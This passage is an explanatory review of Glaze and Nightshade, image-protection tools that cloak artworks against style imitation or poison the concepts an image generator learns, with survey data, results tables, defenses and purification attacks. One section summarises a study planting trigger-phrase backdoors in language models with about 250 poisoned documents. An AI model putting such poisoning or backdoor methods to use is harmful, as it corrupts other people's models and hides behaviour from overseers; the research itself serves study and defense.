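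Fawkes could not do what Van Deun wanted, but she told the lab about an online meeting on image generators held by the Concept Art Association, an organisation for artists who design characters and settings for films and games. Karla Ortiz, the host, introduced Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes who had searched for his name and found AI-generated pictures. Zhao suggested a tool that would measure how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so the artist might claim a share of the profits. Ortiz wanted something more combative. She said she would love bananas to come out if anyone put her name into a prompt. The lab started work that December and released Glaze in March 2023.

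Ortiz and other professionals gave the team artworks for its tests, advised on how much visible change artists would accept, and passed surveys on to their colleagues. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,207 responses to the first survey, 96% of them from full-time, part-time or freelance artists. Nearly all the artists (97%) expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. More than 95% posted work online, and 53% of those had cut back or expected to. Over half of those cutting back thought that doing so would significantly affect their careers, because clients find artists through the work they post.

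The survey probably overstates how worried artists in general were, because it reached them through the networks of people already campaigning on the issue, including Ortiz, the lead plaintiff in a class action against AI image companies. But the respondents were the people most likely to use such a tool, so their views were a reasonable guide to its design.

### How a model learns one artist's style

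A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has three main parts. A feature extractor computes a picture's features, a generator predicts features from a caption, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Shan explains in his dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), that training adds random noise to a picture's features and the generator learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the generator starts from noise and a prompt.

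Companies train these models on billions of captioned pictures from the web. If enough captions contain an artist's name, an imitator needs only a prompt such as "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski". For less famous artists, the imitator can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of the artist's works. About 20 are enough. The imitator captions each one with a description of the scene and the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". Because the scenes differ but the name stays the same, the model learns to associate the name with what the pictures have in common, which is mainly their style.

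Fine-tuning took Shan and colleagues an average of 18 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. In one early case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it for anyone to use. The website CivitAI became a marketplace for such models.

### Why a face cloak wastes its effort on a painting

A face recogniser's features mainly describe who is in the picture, so a small change to the picture can shift them far enough to match a different person. An image generator's features must contain enough information to rebuild the whole picture, including its objects, their positions and its colours. Fawkes would push all of these features towards those of another picture, although an artist who doesn't mind a model learning that she paints castles only needs to stop it learning how she paints them.

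Suppose an extractor describes a picture with nine numbers, eight for content and one for style, and a barely visible change can move those numbers a total distance of at most 4 units. A painting by another artist might differ from the original by 6 in every number, a distance of √(9 × 6²) = 18. Moving 4 units towards it changes each number by only 1.33, including the one for style. If the target is instead a copy of the original that differs only in style, all 4 units go into changing the style number, three times as much.

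No single number in a real extractor represents style. Colour may matter most in an impressionist picture and shape in a cubist one. Shan and colleagues saw no clear way to define style mathematically, so they had another model make the copy. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, Zhao describes this as using the model to learn which parts of an image have most to do with style.

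The team confirmed the difference by adapting Fawkes to artworks, using the same feature extractor and limit on visible change as Glaze. Artists judged that the adapted version prevented imitation in 41% of cases, compared with over 90% for Glaze.

### Computing the cloak

Glaze first chooses a target style T. The researchers assembled 1,119 candidates from the names of artists and genres in WikiArt, a public collection of paintings. For each candidate, the program averages the features of a few pictures and measures the distance from the average for the user's own work. It then picks one at random from the roughly 280 candidates between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A style too close to the user's own would be useless, because few people would notice if an impressionist's imitator produced Fauvist pictures instead.

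Next, the program uses style transfer to make a copy of each artwork x in the target style, keeping the subject and composition. Stable Diffusion can do this from a prompt such as "an oil painting by Van Gogh". The copy, written Ω(x, T), serves only as a target for the calculation, and the artist never publishes it.

In the last step, Glaze searches for a perturbation δ that brings the features of the original close to those of the copy:

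minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Φ is again the feature extractor, and the first term is the squared distance between the two lists of features. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. The penalty works as in Fawkes, with p as the limit and α as the weight. The researchers ran the search for 500 steps with p = 0.05, which took 1.2 minutes per artwork on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

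The artist posts the altered image x + δ. If an imitator fine-tunes a model on these pictures, the model learns to associate the artist's name with the shifted features. Shan and colleagues advise artists to use the same target style for all their works, presumably because cloaks pointing in different directions would partly cancel out.

They also argue that the cloak can work even if it moves the features only part of the way, because a generator's output changes gradually. A face recogniser returns a name, so a shift that is slightly too small has no effect on it. If the style number in the toy example is 2 for the original and 8 for the target, a cloak that reaches only 5 still makes the model produce a mixture of the two styles, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. A client who wanted a convincing imitation would probably reject it.

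### Artists judge the imitations

Four working artists each gave the team 26 to 34 private works that were not in the public datasets used to train the models. The team added 195 historical artists from WikiArt, whose works the models had already partly learned. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 80% of the works, then prompted it with captions of the rest.

For the main measure, artists from the surveys saw four imitations beside four originals and rated on a five-point scale how well Glaze had protected the artist. Ratings of "successful" or "very successful" counted as successes. The ratings covered 13 of the imitated artists, and at least ten people judged each attempt. Of the 1,156 artists in the first survey, 151 took part in a second one that tested harder conditions. The table gives the share of successful ratings. DALL·E-mega is an open model based on OpenAI's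 first DALL·E.

| Model | Artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Current | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Current | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |

The 30% or so for DALL·E-mega without Glaze shows a weakness of this measure. The model drew so poorly that many raters considered the artist safe anyway. The ratings therefore reflect both how well the model copied the style and how well it drew. The raters also had a stake in the result, since over 88% said they would like to use Glaze.

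The second measure used the image model CLIP instead of raters' opinions. The team used CLIP to predict the three most likely genres of each imitation, and counted Glaze as successful if the artist's real genre was not among them. For Stable Diffusion, this happened 96% of the time with Glaze and no more than 2.4% without it. Genres are broad, so the test would miss an imitation that stayed in the right genre but failed to resemble the artist's work. Still, the two measures agree closely, which is good evidence that the cloaks changed what the models learned in these experiments.

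An imitator can generate many pictures and keep the best. The researchers tested this by generating 100 pictures per prompt and using CLIP to look for any in the right genre. They found at least one in only 4.3% of cases, and over 94% of the artists who saw these pictures still rated the protection successful.

### How much change will artists accept?

The researchers showed each of the 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked works and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. More than 92% were willing at p = 0.05, and almost a third (32.8%) would accept p = 0.2, a change anyone can see. Many said losing their style would be worse, and over 80% already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution.

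Stronger cloaks raised the share of successful ratings only slightly, from 93.3% at p = 0.05 to 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2. Most artists in the test therefore had little reason to accept a stronger cloak, at least against an imitator who didn't try to remove it.

### Other extractors and unprotected works

Like a face cloak, a style cloak may have to work against a feature extractor other than the one used to compute it. Most established artists also have unprotected works online. Shan reports success rates, as judged by artists, for both situations.

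| Condition | Successful ratings |
|---|---|
| Same extractor, every work cloaked | 93.5% |
| Extractor with a different design | 91.3% |
| Extractor with a different design and different training data | 90.2% |
| 75% of works cloaked | 91.5% |
| 50% of works cloaked | 90.1% |
| 25% of works cloaked | 87.2% |
| No works cloaked | 4.3% |

Glaze also worked against Scenario.gg, a commercial service that fine-tunes a model on pictures its customers upload. The researchers did not know which model the service used, but over 92% of ratings counted as successful protection.

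The result for 25% is surprisingly high, since a much smaller share of uncloaked photos was enough to defeat Fawkes in most cases. Part of the difference may be that a generator's output changes gradually, so a few cloaked works can spoil an imitation without determining its style. It may also matter that raters only had to find the imitation unconvincing.

This tolerance matters mainly for artists who produce a lot. Over 40% of artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing number each year. An artist with 100 works online who adds 25 cloaked ones in a year will have cloaked 20% of the total. Zhao argued in the University of Chicago's announcement that cloaked works would gradually damage a model's ability to copy the artist, because companies have to keep scraping new data. But an imitator who needs only 20 works can choose ones from before March 2023, none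 of which are cloaked, and the relevant figure in the table is then 4.3%. Shan and colleagues concede that established artists remain exposed to this. About 81% of the artists said their style had changed over their careers, though only half of those were less concerned about the theft of their older styles.

The high rates for historical artists come from an experiment in which the imitator fine-tunes a model on cloaked paintings. But anyone who wants a fake Van Gogh can use the original model, without any cloaked pictures. The Glaze Project, the lab's website for the tool, now warns that Glaze is less effective, or not effective at all, for styles that a model already knows, such as Van Gogh's.

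### The team's own attempts to remove the cloak

The researchers assumed that an imitator might know how Glaze works. They added noise to the cloaked pictures or compressed them before fine-tuning, which weakened the cloaks but also spoiled the imitations, because a model trained on noisy pictures generates noisy pictures. When they cleaned up the imitations with other software, Glaze's success rate stayed above 85%. It stayed above 88% when they retrained the extractor on Glaze's output, the method that had defeated Fawkes.

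In each case, the artists still rated the protection successful partly because the countermeasure had made the imitations ugly. That gives less assurance than a cloak that survives intact, because better image-cleaning software could remove the cloak without ruining the art. Other researchers later pursued this approach with considerable success.

### From a paper to a service

The lab released Glaze as a free program for Windows and Mac. It soon learned that many of its users draw on tablets or phones and that few own a computer with a powerful graphics card. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, which runs on servers the lab rents from Amazon. Artists need an invitation, which is free to anyone who does not use generative AI tools. Zhao also hands out invitations in person. He said on the Glaze Project's Bluesky account that he would bring about 500 to the LightBox Expo, an art convention,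 in October 2025.

Version 2.0 made the cloaks less noticeable on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, where they show most. The Glaze Project released version 2.1 in response to an attack published in June 2024. The latest version, according to the project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, is 2.2 for Windows, which supports NVIDIA's newer graphics cards.

Shan and colleagues counted more than 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023. Zhao said at a campus anime convention that the figure had reached five million after 21 months, which would be around the end of 2024, and had since risen to almost seven million. Chicago magazine reports over two million downloads of Nightshade, the lab's second tool for artists. These figures show wide interest, but they don't measure how many artists use the tools, since an artist may download every update, or install the program and never cloak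 a picture.

Glaze has no subscription and no company behind it. Research grants pay for WebGlaze, and the US National Science Foundation and DARPA's GARD programme, which the stop-sign stickers had helped to motivate, supported the work in the 2023 paper. Funding for research on adversarial attacks thus supported work to protect artists from machine learning as well as work to protect machine-learning systems. A group of middle-school pupils in Washington, D.C., also held a bake sale for Glaze and Nightshade.

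Both computer scientists and artists have recognized the work. For 2023, the Glaze Project lists a distinguished paper award and the Internet Defense Prize from USENIX, the Chicago Innovation Award, and a special mention among TIME's best inventions. In 2024, MIT Technology Review named Shan its Innovator of the Year, and the Concept Art Association gave the team its Community Impact Award.

On 25 December 2025, Zhao announced on the Bluesky account a nonprofit called ETCH, short for "Ethnical Technology and Computing for Humanity" (presumably meaning "Ethical"). He did not say in the post whether ETCH would take over the tools or their costs.

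### Why the code is secret

Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations* calls Glaze open source, but the lab has kept the code closed to make attacks harder. This probably helps against casual attackers, who could otherwise study the exact settings and build a tool to undo their effect.

Secrecy helps less against researchers or companies. The paper already describes the method, and anyone can run the program on their own pictures to collect as many pairs of originals and cloaked versions as they like, which is all the retraining attack on Fawkes needed. Secrecy also prevents artists from having an independent expert inspect the code before they install it. Soon after the release, someone anonymously reported Glaze to a list of viruses, and security software began to flag it as malware. The desktop version does run without a network connection, so artists don't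 have to send their pictures to the lab.

### What the lab gains and risks

Releasing Glaze taught the team how artists work and which attacks people would try first, which a paper alone would not have done. Within three months, outsiders had tried to bypass it with a method that imitates an artist from a single picture and with a filter that smooths out small changes. The lab tested both and found that the cloaks still worked. Glaze's users reported problems, recorded instructional videos and helped design the interface. According to slides from the Glaze Project, the tool also gave the researchers a part in policy debates, including talks with the US Copyright Office and with EGAIR, a European artists' group. Shan told Chicago magazine that regulators want honest advice about generative AI and that very few technologists are independent of the large companies.

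That independence can be uncomfortable. Zhao described awkward conversations at conferences, where many colleagues receive funding from Google, Meta and other companies that invest in image generators. Asked about the danger to his career, Shan replied that "my personal risk is less important". His move to Dartmouth suggests that his career has not suffered, but it also shows how university projects lose important contributors when doctoral students leave, since he wrote the algorithm behind Glaze as a doctoral student. Grants also run out, while artists may need updates for as long as anyone builds new models.

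The lab also tests its own product, which has been downloaded millions of times, so it has a reason to hope the product works. It has been fairly open about the limits. Its website links to published attacks, and when the researchers behind the 2024 attack shared their code, the lab added the results and acknowledged that this code produced better pictures than its own version of the attack. But artists still depend largely on the lab to know how safe their work is today.

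Those attackers had questioned whether anyone should release protection that others may later break. In its reply, the Glaze Project compared Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful but imperfect. It argued that artists understand that the struggle is continuous, and will update the program and cloak their pictures again. The comparison is fair for new work but weaker for old work, because updating a virus scanner protects the whole computer, while updating Glaze, like updating Fawkes, does nothing for pictures that others have already saved.

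## Nightshade: altering images to corrupt a model's concepts

Glaze interferes with people who fine-tune a model on one artist's works, but it has little effect on companies that train the original models on millions or billions of scraped pictures. The Chicago lab built Nightshade for use against those companies. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how altered images can make a general image generator draw a cat when any user asks for a dog.

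### Billions of pictures, but few of each thing

Poisoning such a model looked infeasible because earlier attacks needed a large share of the training data. An attacker typically had to control more than 5% of a classifier's training data to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger the attacker chooses, and about 20% to degrade the classifier's overall performance. One backdoor attack on an image generator needed half of the training data. Even 1% of an image generator's training data would be millions of images.

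Shan and colleagues argued that an attacker who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" only has to outweigh the dog pictures in its training data, not the whole dataset. They call the scarcity of pictures for any one concept "concept sparsity", and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset that they put at 600 million captioned pictures. About 0.1% of the pictures are associated with the word "dog", and more than 92% of nouns are each associated with less than 0.04%, or 240,000 pictures.

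A model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy" or "husky". The team therefore used a text encoder to convert each noun into a list of numbers, and counted two nouns as related if their lists were close. Even with related words included, the pictures for each of more than 92% of nouns still made up less than 0.2% of the total. "Dragon" and related words accounted for 0.104% of the pictures, compared with 3.28% for "portrait" and related words.

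These numbers are small only relative to the whole dataset. The paper's introduction puts the number of pictures per concept in the thousands, but 0.104% of 600 million is 624,000. The lower figure fits the much smaller dataset the team used to train its own model.

### Mislabelled pictures as a first test

The simplest attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues tried it on four models. They trained one from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures and updated the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each (50,000 according to the paper's appendix). Companies often update a released model this way because training a new one costs far more.

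The team attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles. They had each poisoned model generate 1,000 pictures of the attacked concept and used CLIP to label them. A picture counted as a success for the attack if CLIP labeled it as anything other than that concept, which happened less than 8% of the time with unpoisoned models. The team also had 185 people rate how well pictures matched the prompts used to generate them.

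The model trained from scratch had learned each concept from an average of 2,260 related pictures. Adding 500 mislabelled ones made it draw the wrong thing 77% of the time by CLIP's classification and 82% by human judgement. With 1,000, the rates rose to 92% and 98%. The three existing models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 pictures, but including 1,000 mislabelled ones in the update still worked more than 90% of the time.

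An attack that pairs images with the wrong captions is easy to stop. Companies already use software that checks whether a caption fits its picture. In the team's test, such a filter caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs but also wrongly removed 10% of the ordinary ones.

### Giving a photo of a dog the features of a cat

Nightshade needs fewer pictures because its pictures all change the model's weights in the same direction. Ordinary photos of dogs differ in breed, background and caption, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out, and a few consistent examples can outweigh many varied ones. Similarly, a person who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, while someone who takes them all in one direction ends up 100 steps away. The comparison is rough because real training pictures are not random.

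To make a model draw cats for "dog", the program works as follows:

1. It ranks captions that contain "dog" by how close their text features are to those of the word itself. A caption about a dog ranks above one about a birthday party where a dog is present. The program chooses at random among the top 5,000, so a defender cannot repeat the selection.
2. It has an open image generator produce "a photo of a cat". The result is a typical cat as such models represent it, with less variation than real photos.
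3. It takes the real dog photo that belongs to the chosen caption and alters it until its features resemble those of the generated cat.

The last step uses the same minimisation as Glaze, but the target is a picture of something else instead of a restyled copy of the same artwork. The limit on visible change was 0.07, slightly looser than Glaze's usual 0.05. Altering each picture took about 94 seconds on a graphics card.

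The image generator learns from features, so it gets features close to a cat's with a caption about a dog. A person checking the data sees a dog photo with a suitable caption.

Much of Nightshade's strength probably comes from the choice of captions and targets. When the team used Glaze's method to make the poisoned images, a successful attack took about 800 of them, almost as many as with plain mislabelling.

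### What a hundred pictures changed

After training on 50 Nightshade images, the four models drew the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time. With 200, the rate exceeded 84% for all of them. Some of the other pictures they drew were also poor, such as a dog with six legs. With 25 Nightshade images, people considered only 40% of the pictures counted as correct to be usable.

| | Mislabelled pictures | Nightshade |
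|---|---|---|
| Number needed for a reliable effect | 500–1,000 | About 100 |
| Does the picture fit its caption to a person? | No | Yes |
| Share that the caption filter caught | 89% | 47% |

The attack also worked on prompts that placed the concept in a new setting or style, with success rates of 89% to 91%. When the attacker used a different model from the one under attack to create the poisoned images, 200 images gave a success rate of 72% to 90%. Later training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. A model trained on 500 poisoned images still failed 84% of the time after an update with 200,000 clean ones.

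### Damage to neighbouring concepts

If poisoning affected only the word "dog", a user could type "puppy" instead. Shan and colleagues therefore tested other words on poisoned versions of SDXL and grouped the words by how far their text features were from those of the poisoned concept. The last two columns give the share of wrong pictures.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | With 100 poisoned pictures | With 300 poisoned pictures |
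|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The rates in the last row are no higher than an unpoisoned model's error rate, so one attack damages at most a few dozen concepts.

Poisoning one term can also damage images for terms that are far from it as text but often occur with it. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, but not pictures in Van Gogh's style. In a larger test with 195 artists, the team poisoned an art style with 200 pictures, then used prompts that named only an artist known for that style, such as Picasso for cubism. These prompts failed at least 91% of the time. Artists who work in the same style could therefore protect each other from prompts that use their names,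 even without agreeing to.

### Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once

Two poisons can affect the same prompt. After the team poisoned "dog" to produce "cat" and "fantasy art" to produce "impressionism", a prompt with both poisoned terms produced an impressionist cat. With hundreds of poisoned concepts, however, SDXL began to fail even on prompts the attack did not target. The table gives two standard measures: how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better) and the FID score, which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better).

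| Model | Match with prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no poison | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| An image generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

This result depends much less on concept sparsity. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images. That is a fifth of the data in an update with 100,000 clean images, and a third if the update has only 50,000. These shares are as large as those required by attacks that had seemed infeasible. Causing similar damage to the model trained from scratch took 500 poisoned concepts, or about 5% of its training data.

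### Why the whole model fails

The first paper offered only a brief guess at the cause. The lab returned to the question in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), which examines cross-attention, the part of an image generator that links words in the prompt to regions of the picture. Researchers can display these links as a map for each word. In a normal model, the map for "bird" shows the outline of a bird. After the team poisoned "bird" with pictures that had the features of chandeliers, the map showed a chandelier. When they poisoned several hundred concepts, the maps became scattered noise, even for unpoisoned words such as "seashell".

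Ding and colleagues explain this as a matching problem. The model has to match a space of captions to a space of pictures, and each training pair is an example of a correct match. They measure how hard the task is with a quantity called alignment difficulty (AD), where "alignment" means only the matching of words and pictures:

AD = w × F + (1 − w) × S

F is the average distance between a picture and its own caption. S is the average, over every two training pairs, of the difference between how far apart their pictures are and how far apart their captions are. The weight w was 0.8.

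Suppose a dataset has one picture of a dog and one of a chandelier, each at a distance of 0.1 from its caption. The two pictures are 1 apart, and so are the two captions, so F is 0.1, S is 0 and AD is 0.08. If an attacker replaces the dog picture with a copy of the chandelier picture, the copy might be 0.9 from the caption "dog", which raises F to 0.5. The pictures are now 0 apart, while the captions are still 1 apart. S rises to 0.5 rather than 1 because the average also includes the comparison of each image-caption pair with itself. AD rises to 0.5.

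Poisoning one concept in a large dataset hardly changes the alignment difficulty (AD), a measure of how hard it is to learn which images go with which text. The model therefore learns the false pairing as easily as a true one. When many concepts are poisoned, the examples contradict each other in so many ways that, according to Ding and colleagues, no practical model can learn them all. The trained model then produces a weighted average of unrelated images.

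Only part of this explanation has a proof. The theorem shows that, in a simplified case where concepts are completely separate, there is some set of poisoned data for which AD rises with the number of poisoned concepts. The collapse into averages is a conjecture, and the theory cannot predict how high AD must be to cause it.

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pictures, with 40 poisoned ones for each attacked concept. They counted a generated picture as usable if it matched its prompt and scored well on a measure of visual appeal.

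| Poisoned concepts | Type of poison | Share of training data | AD | Usable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0.441 | 88.4% |
| 100 | Mislabelled | 8% | 0.470 | 57.6% |
| 500 | Mislabelled | 40% | 0.592 | 35.6% |
| 100 | Nightshade | 8% | 0.446 | 66.3% |
| 500 | Nightshade | 40% | 0.465 | 47.3% |

For each type of poison, image quality fell as AD rose, and unpoisoned concepts degraded about as much as poisoned ones. But AD does not predict the damage across types. Nightshade with 500 poisoned concepts had a slightly lower AD than mislabelling with 100 poisoned concepts, yet the model it poisoned produced fewer usable images.

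The effect also depended on the base model. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, poisoning 100 concepts with mislabelled pictures reduced the share of usable generated images from 89% to 18%, and many of the images were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that an unstable decoder is the cause.

A smaller test fits the theory less well. The team trained a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object, and poisoned some of them. With two kinds poisoned, accuracy on the others fell from 96% to 62%, but with eight poisoned, accuracy on the remaining two was 87%. Under the theory, poisoning more kinds should do more damage to the rest, although ten kinds are probably too few for a fair test.

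### Filters and backup copies

Shan and colleagues also tested defenses a company might use if it knew how Nightshade worked. Removing the pictures with the highest training loss eliminated only 47% of the poisoned ones, leaving 159 of 300, more than enough for the attack. Replacing every caption with an automatic one lowered the success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning software still described an altered photo of a dog as a dog.

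The caption filter failed for a similar reason. It uses a different feature extractor from the image generator, and Nightshade's perturbations transfer poorly to it. The researchers acknowledged that a company might improve the filter by adapting it to the features Nightshade attacks, but they did not test this. Other researchers later built a dedicated detector called LightShed.

Shan and colleagues point out that even a perfect filter would give some artists what they want, because a company that removes Nightshade images no longer trains on them. This holds only if the company discards the images instead of cleaning them.

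Ding and colleagues say the practical solution for a company that finds the damage too late is to go back to an earlier copy of its model. The company would lose the update but keep a working product. Routine tests before release would probably reveal a model that draws noise for every prompt, but a few corrupted concepts would be easier to miss.

### From test models to commercial ones

Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about their work on Nightshade before publishing it. They released the tool as a free app in January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days (University of Chicago, *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days*, 2024). The download count doesn't show how many altered images entered training sets or how they affected the models trained on them.

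The experiments do not settle this either, because the team trained or updated every model itself and did not test the effect on any deployed commercial model. The team also knew that all the poisoned pictures would be in the training data, whereas an artist cannot know which of her pictures a company will collect.

When the researchers added clean pictures to the training data of the model they had built from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. For "dragon" in a dataset of 600 million pictures, that would be about 12,500. This extrapolates far beyond the largest training run they tested, so the true number could be quite different.

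Poisoning an update to an existing model takes far fewer images. If an update of 100,000 images has the same mix as LAION-Aesthetic, only about 104 relate to dragons, so adding 100 poisoned ones would corrupt almost half of the update's dragon images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises Nightshade as finding that "even tens of samples" are enough, and links this to concept sparsity in datasets such as LAION-Aesthetic. The experiments support that claim for small updates, but not for a new model trained on the whole dataset.

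### Backdoors from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the amount of clean training data hardly affected how many poisoned documents an attack needed. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

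The attack worked on every size of model with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data. The amount of clean data also made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased it from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

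The study supports the general point that a huge dataset doesn't in itself protect an image generator. The fixed number of 250 probably doesn't carry over to Nightshade, though, because Nightshade has to outweigh much more clean data. An attacker planting a secret trigger can choose a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so almost nothing in the training data contradicts the poison. Nightshade targets words like "dog", which occurs in hundreds of thousands of captions, most of them for pictures of real dogs. A secret trigger would be little use to an artist, because people who generate pictures would never type it.

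It is also uncertain how long the backdoors last. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the additional training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. Like the Chicago lab, they poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, not a product in public use.

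## Detecting and removing the protective alterations

Glaze and Nightshade can work only if their alterations are still in a picture when someone trains a model on it. Removing the alterations before training is called purification. The Chicago lab tried several ways to weaken its own tools' protection and found that it mostly held. Other researchers have had much more success weakening it, first with a public model for enlarging pictures and by 2026 with a short written instruction to an ordinary image generator.

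### Why small alterations are easy to erase

Most artists will post an altered picture only if viewers hardly notice the change. An imitator wants only the noticeable features, such as the colours, outlines and brushwork that make a picture look like the artist's. In principle, a program could therefore remove the protection without losing anything the imitator wants, by keeping everything people see in the picture and replacing the rest.

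Smoothing is a crude version of such a program. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a plain sky each have a brightness of 0.50, and the protection changes them to 0.53 and 0.47. Averaging the two restores 0.50 for both. But if the pixels lie on either side of an outline, with brightnesses of 0.20 and 0.80, averaging turns both into 0.50 and the outline disappears.

An image generator does better because it has learned from a huge number of pictures what skies and outlines normally look like. The imitator first adds random noise, typically about 0.10 per pixel in this example, which hides a change of 0.03. The generator then removes the noise. Where the noisy pixels no longer show whether the sky was 0.50 or 0.53, it fills in a typical sky. A strong outline is easier to recover because a difference of 0.60 stands out from the noise, but faint texture can disappear along with the protection.

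The imitator also has more room for error than the artist. Nobody else needs to see the cleaned copies, so they can contain small mistakes as long as a model can still learn the style from them. With only about 20 pictures, an imitator can try several methods, fine-tune a model on each cleaned set and keep the best result. The artist cannot respond, because she can't change copies that someone has already saved.

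### IMPRESS and noisy upscaling

IMPRESS, an early purification method, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in late 2023. Its designers shared their code with the Chicago lab. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledged the original paper's promising results but reported that they had found several limitations in their own tests with the code.

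In June 2024, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr posed a more serious challenge with *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, later published at ICLR 2025. They tested Glaze 1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and included some results for Glaze 2.0.

In their best-known method, noisy upscaling, the imitator adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs it through the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a public model for enlarging pictures. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* why the noise matters. Without it, the upscaler leaves the protection in place. But the upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, so when noise is added, it removes both the noise and the protection.

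The Chicago lab tested added noise but cleaned up only the finished imitations, after the models had learned the noise as part of the style. Noisy upscaling avoids this problem by cleaning the pictures before training.

Hönig and colleagues then ran a user study that compared imitations based on protected art with those based on unprotected art. They concluded that an imitator could easily bypass all the protections, and that the tools gave artists a false sense of security. According to *GLEAN* (2024), which presents another removal method, even cleaning protected pictures with IMPRESS led to slightly better imitations in this study than leaving them uncleaned.

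This comparison with imitations of unprotected art is a stricter test of protection than the Chicago lab's survey because it accounts for the model's own failings. In the survey, Glaze could look effective just because the model drew badly.

### The Glaze team's answer

Hönig and colleagues told the Chicago lab about the attack before publishing it, and the lab thanked them. The lab built its own version of noisy upscaling and confirmed that the method had a significant effect on Glaze 1 and some effect on Glaze 2.0.

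According to the Glaze Project, the added noise destroys many small parts of the picture, including some of the artist's own pixels as well as the protection, and the generator fills the gaps with guesses. In the lab's tests, this often spoiled faces and textured art. It did much less damage to pictures with smooth, flat colours and to styles that the original model could already generate well, such as anime and cartoons. The lab's objection is plausible, but it implies that Glaze gives the weakest protection to the many illustrators who work in flat colour, whose pictures also show its changes most visibly.

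In response, the lab released Glaze 2.1 with what it called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling, and said it was planning a stronger update. It published sample results for detailed photographs, highly textured art and art with smooth gradients. These samples are much weaker evidence than a survey like the one in the original Glaze paper, because a few pictures cannot show how often the update works.

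The update also faced a new attack within about three months. *GLEAN* trained a removal model specifically on pictures protected with Glaze 2.1 and described its own results as promising. The episode shows how quickly someone can use a protection tool's latest version to train a remover.

### Does a false sense of security harm artists?

The two groups disagree about more than the attack's success rate. The Glaze Project understands Hönig and colleagues to mean that nobody should release a protection tool that others may later break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. The project rejects both claims, arguing that artists suffer harm every day, so a tool can do much good even if it eventually fails, and that its critics underestimate how much work artists will put into protecting their art. Hönig and colleagues urge people to develop alternatives that do not depend on technology.

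Who is right depends on what an artist would do without the tool. If she would post her work anyway, protecting it takes some time and slightly changes its appearance, but otherwise can only help her. If she would keep it offline, a broken tool may lead her to expose work she could have kept from imitators. This second group may be large. In the Chicago lab's survey, over half of the artists who posted online had already cut back because of AI imitation or expected to. But posting also brings them clients, so some might take the risk even if they understood it.

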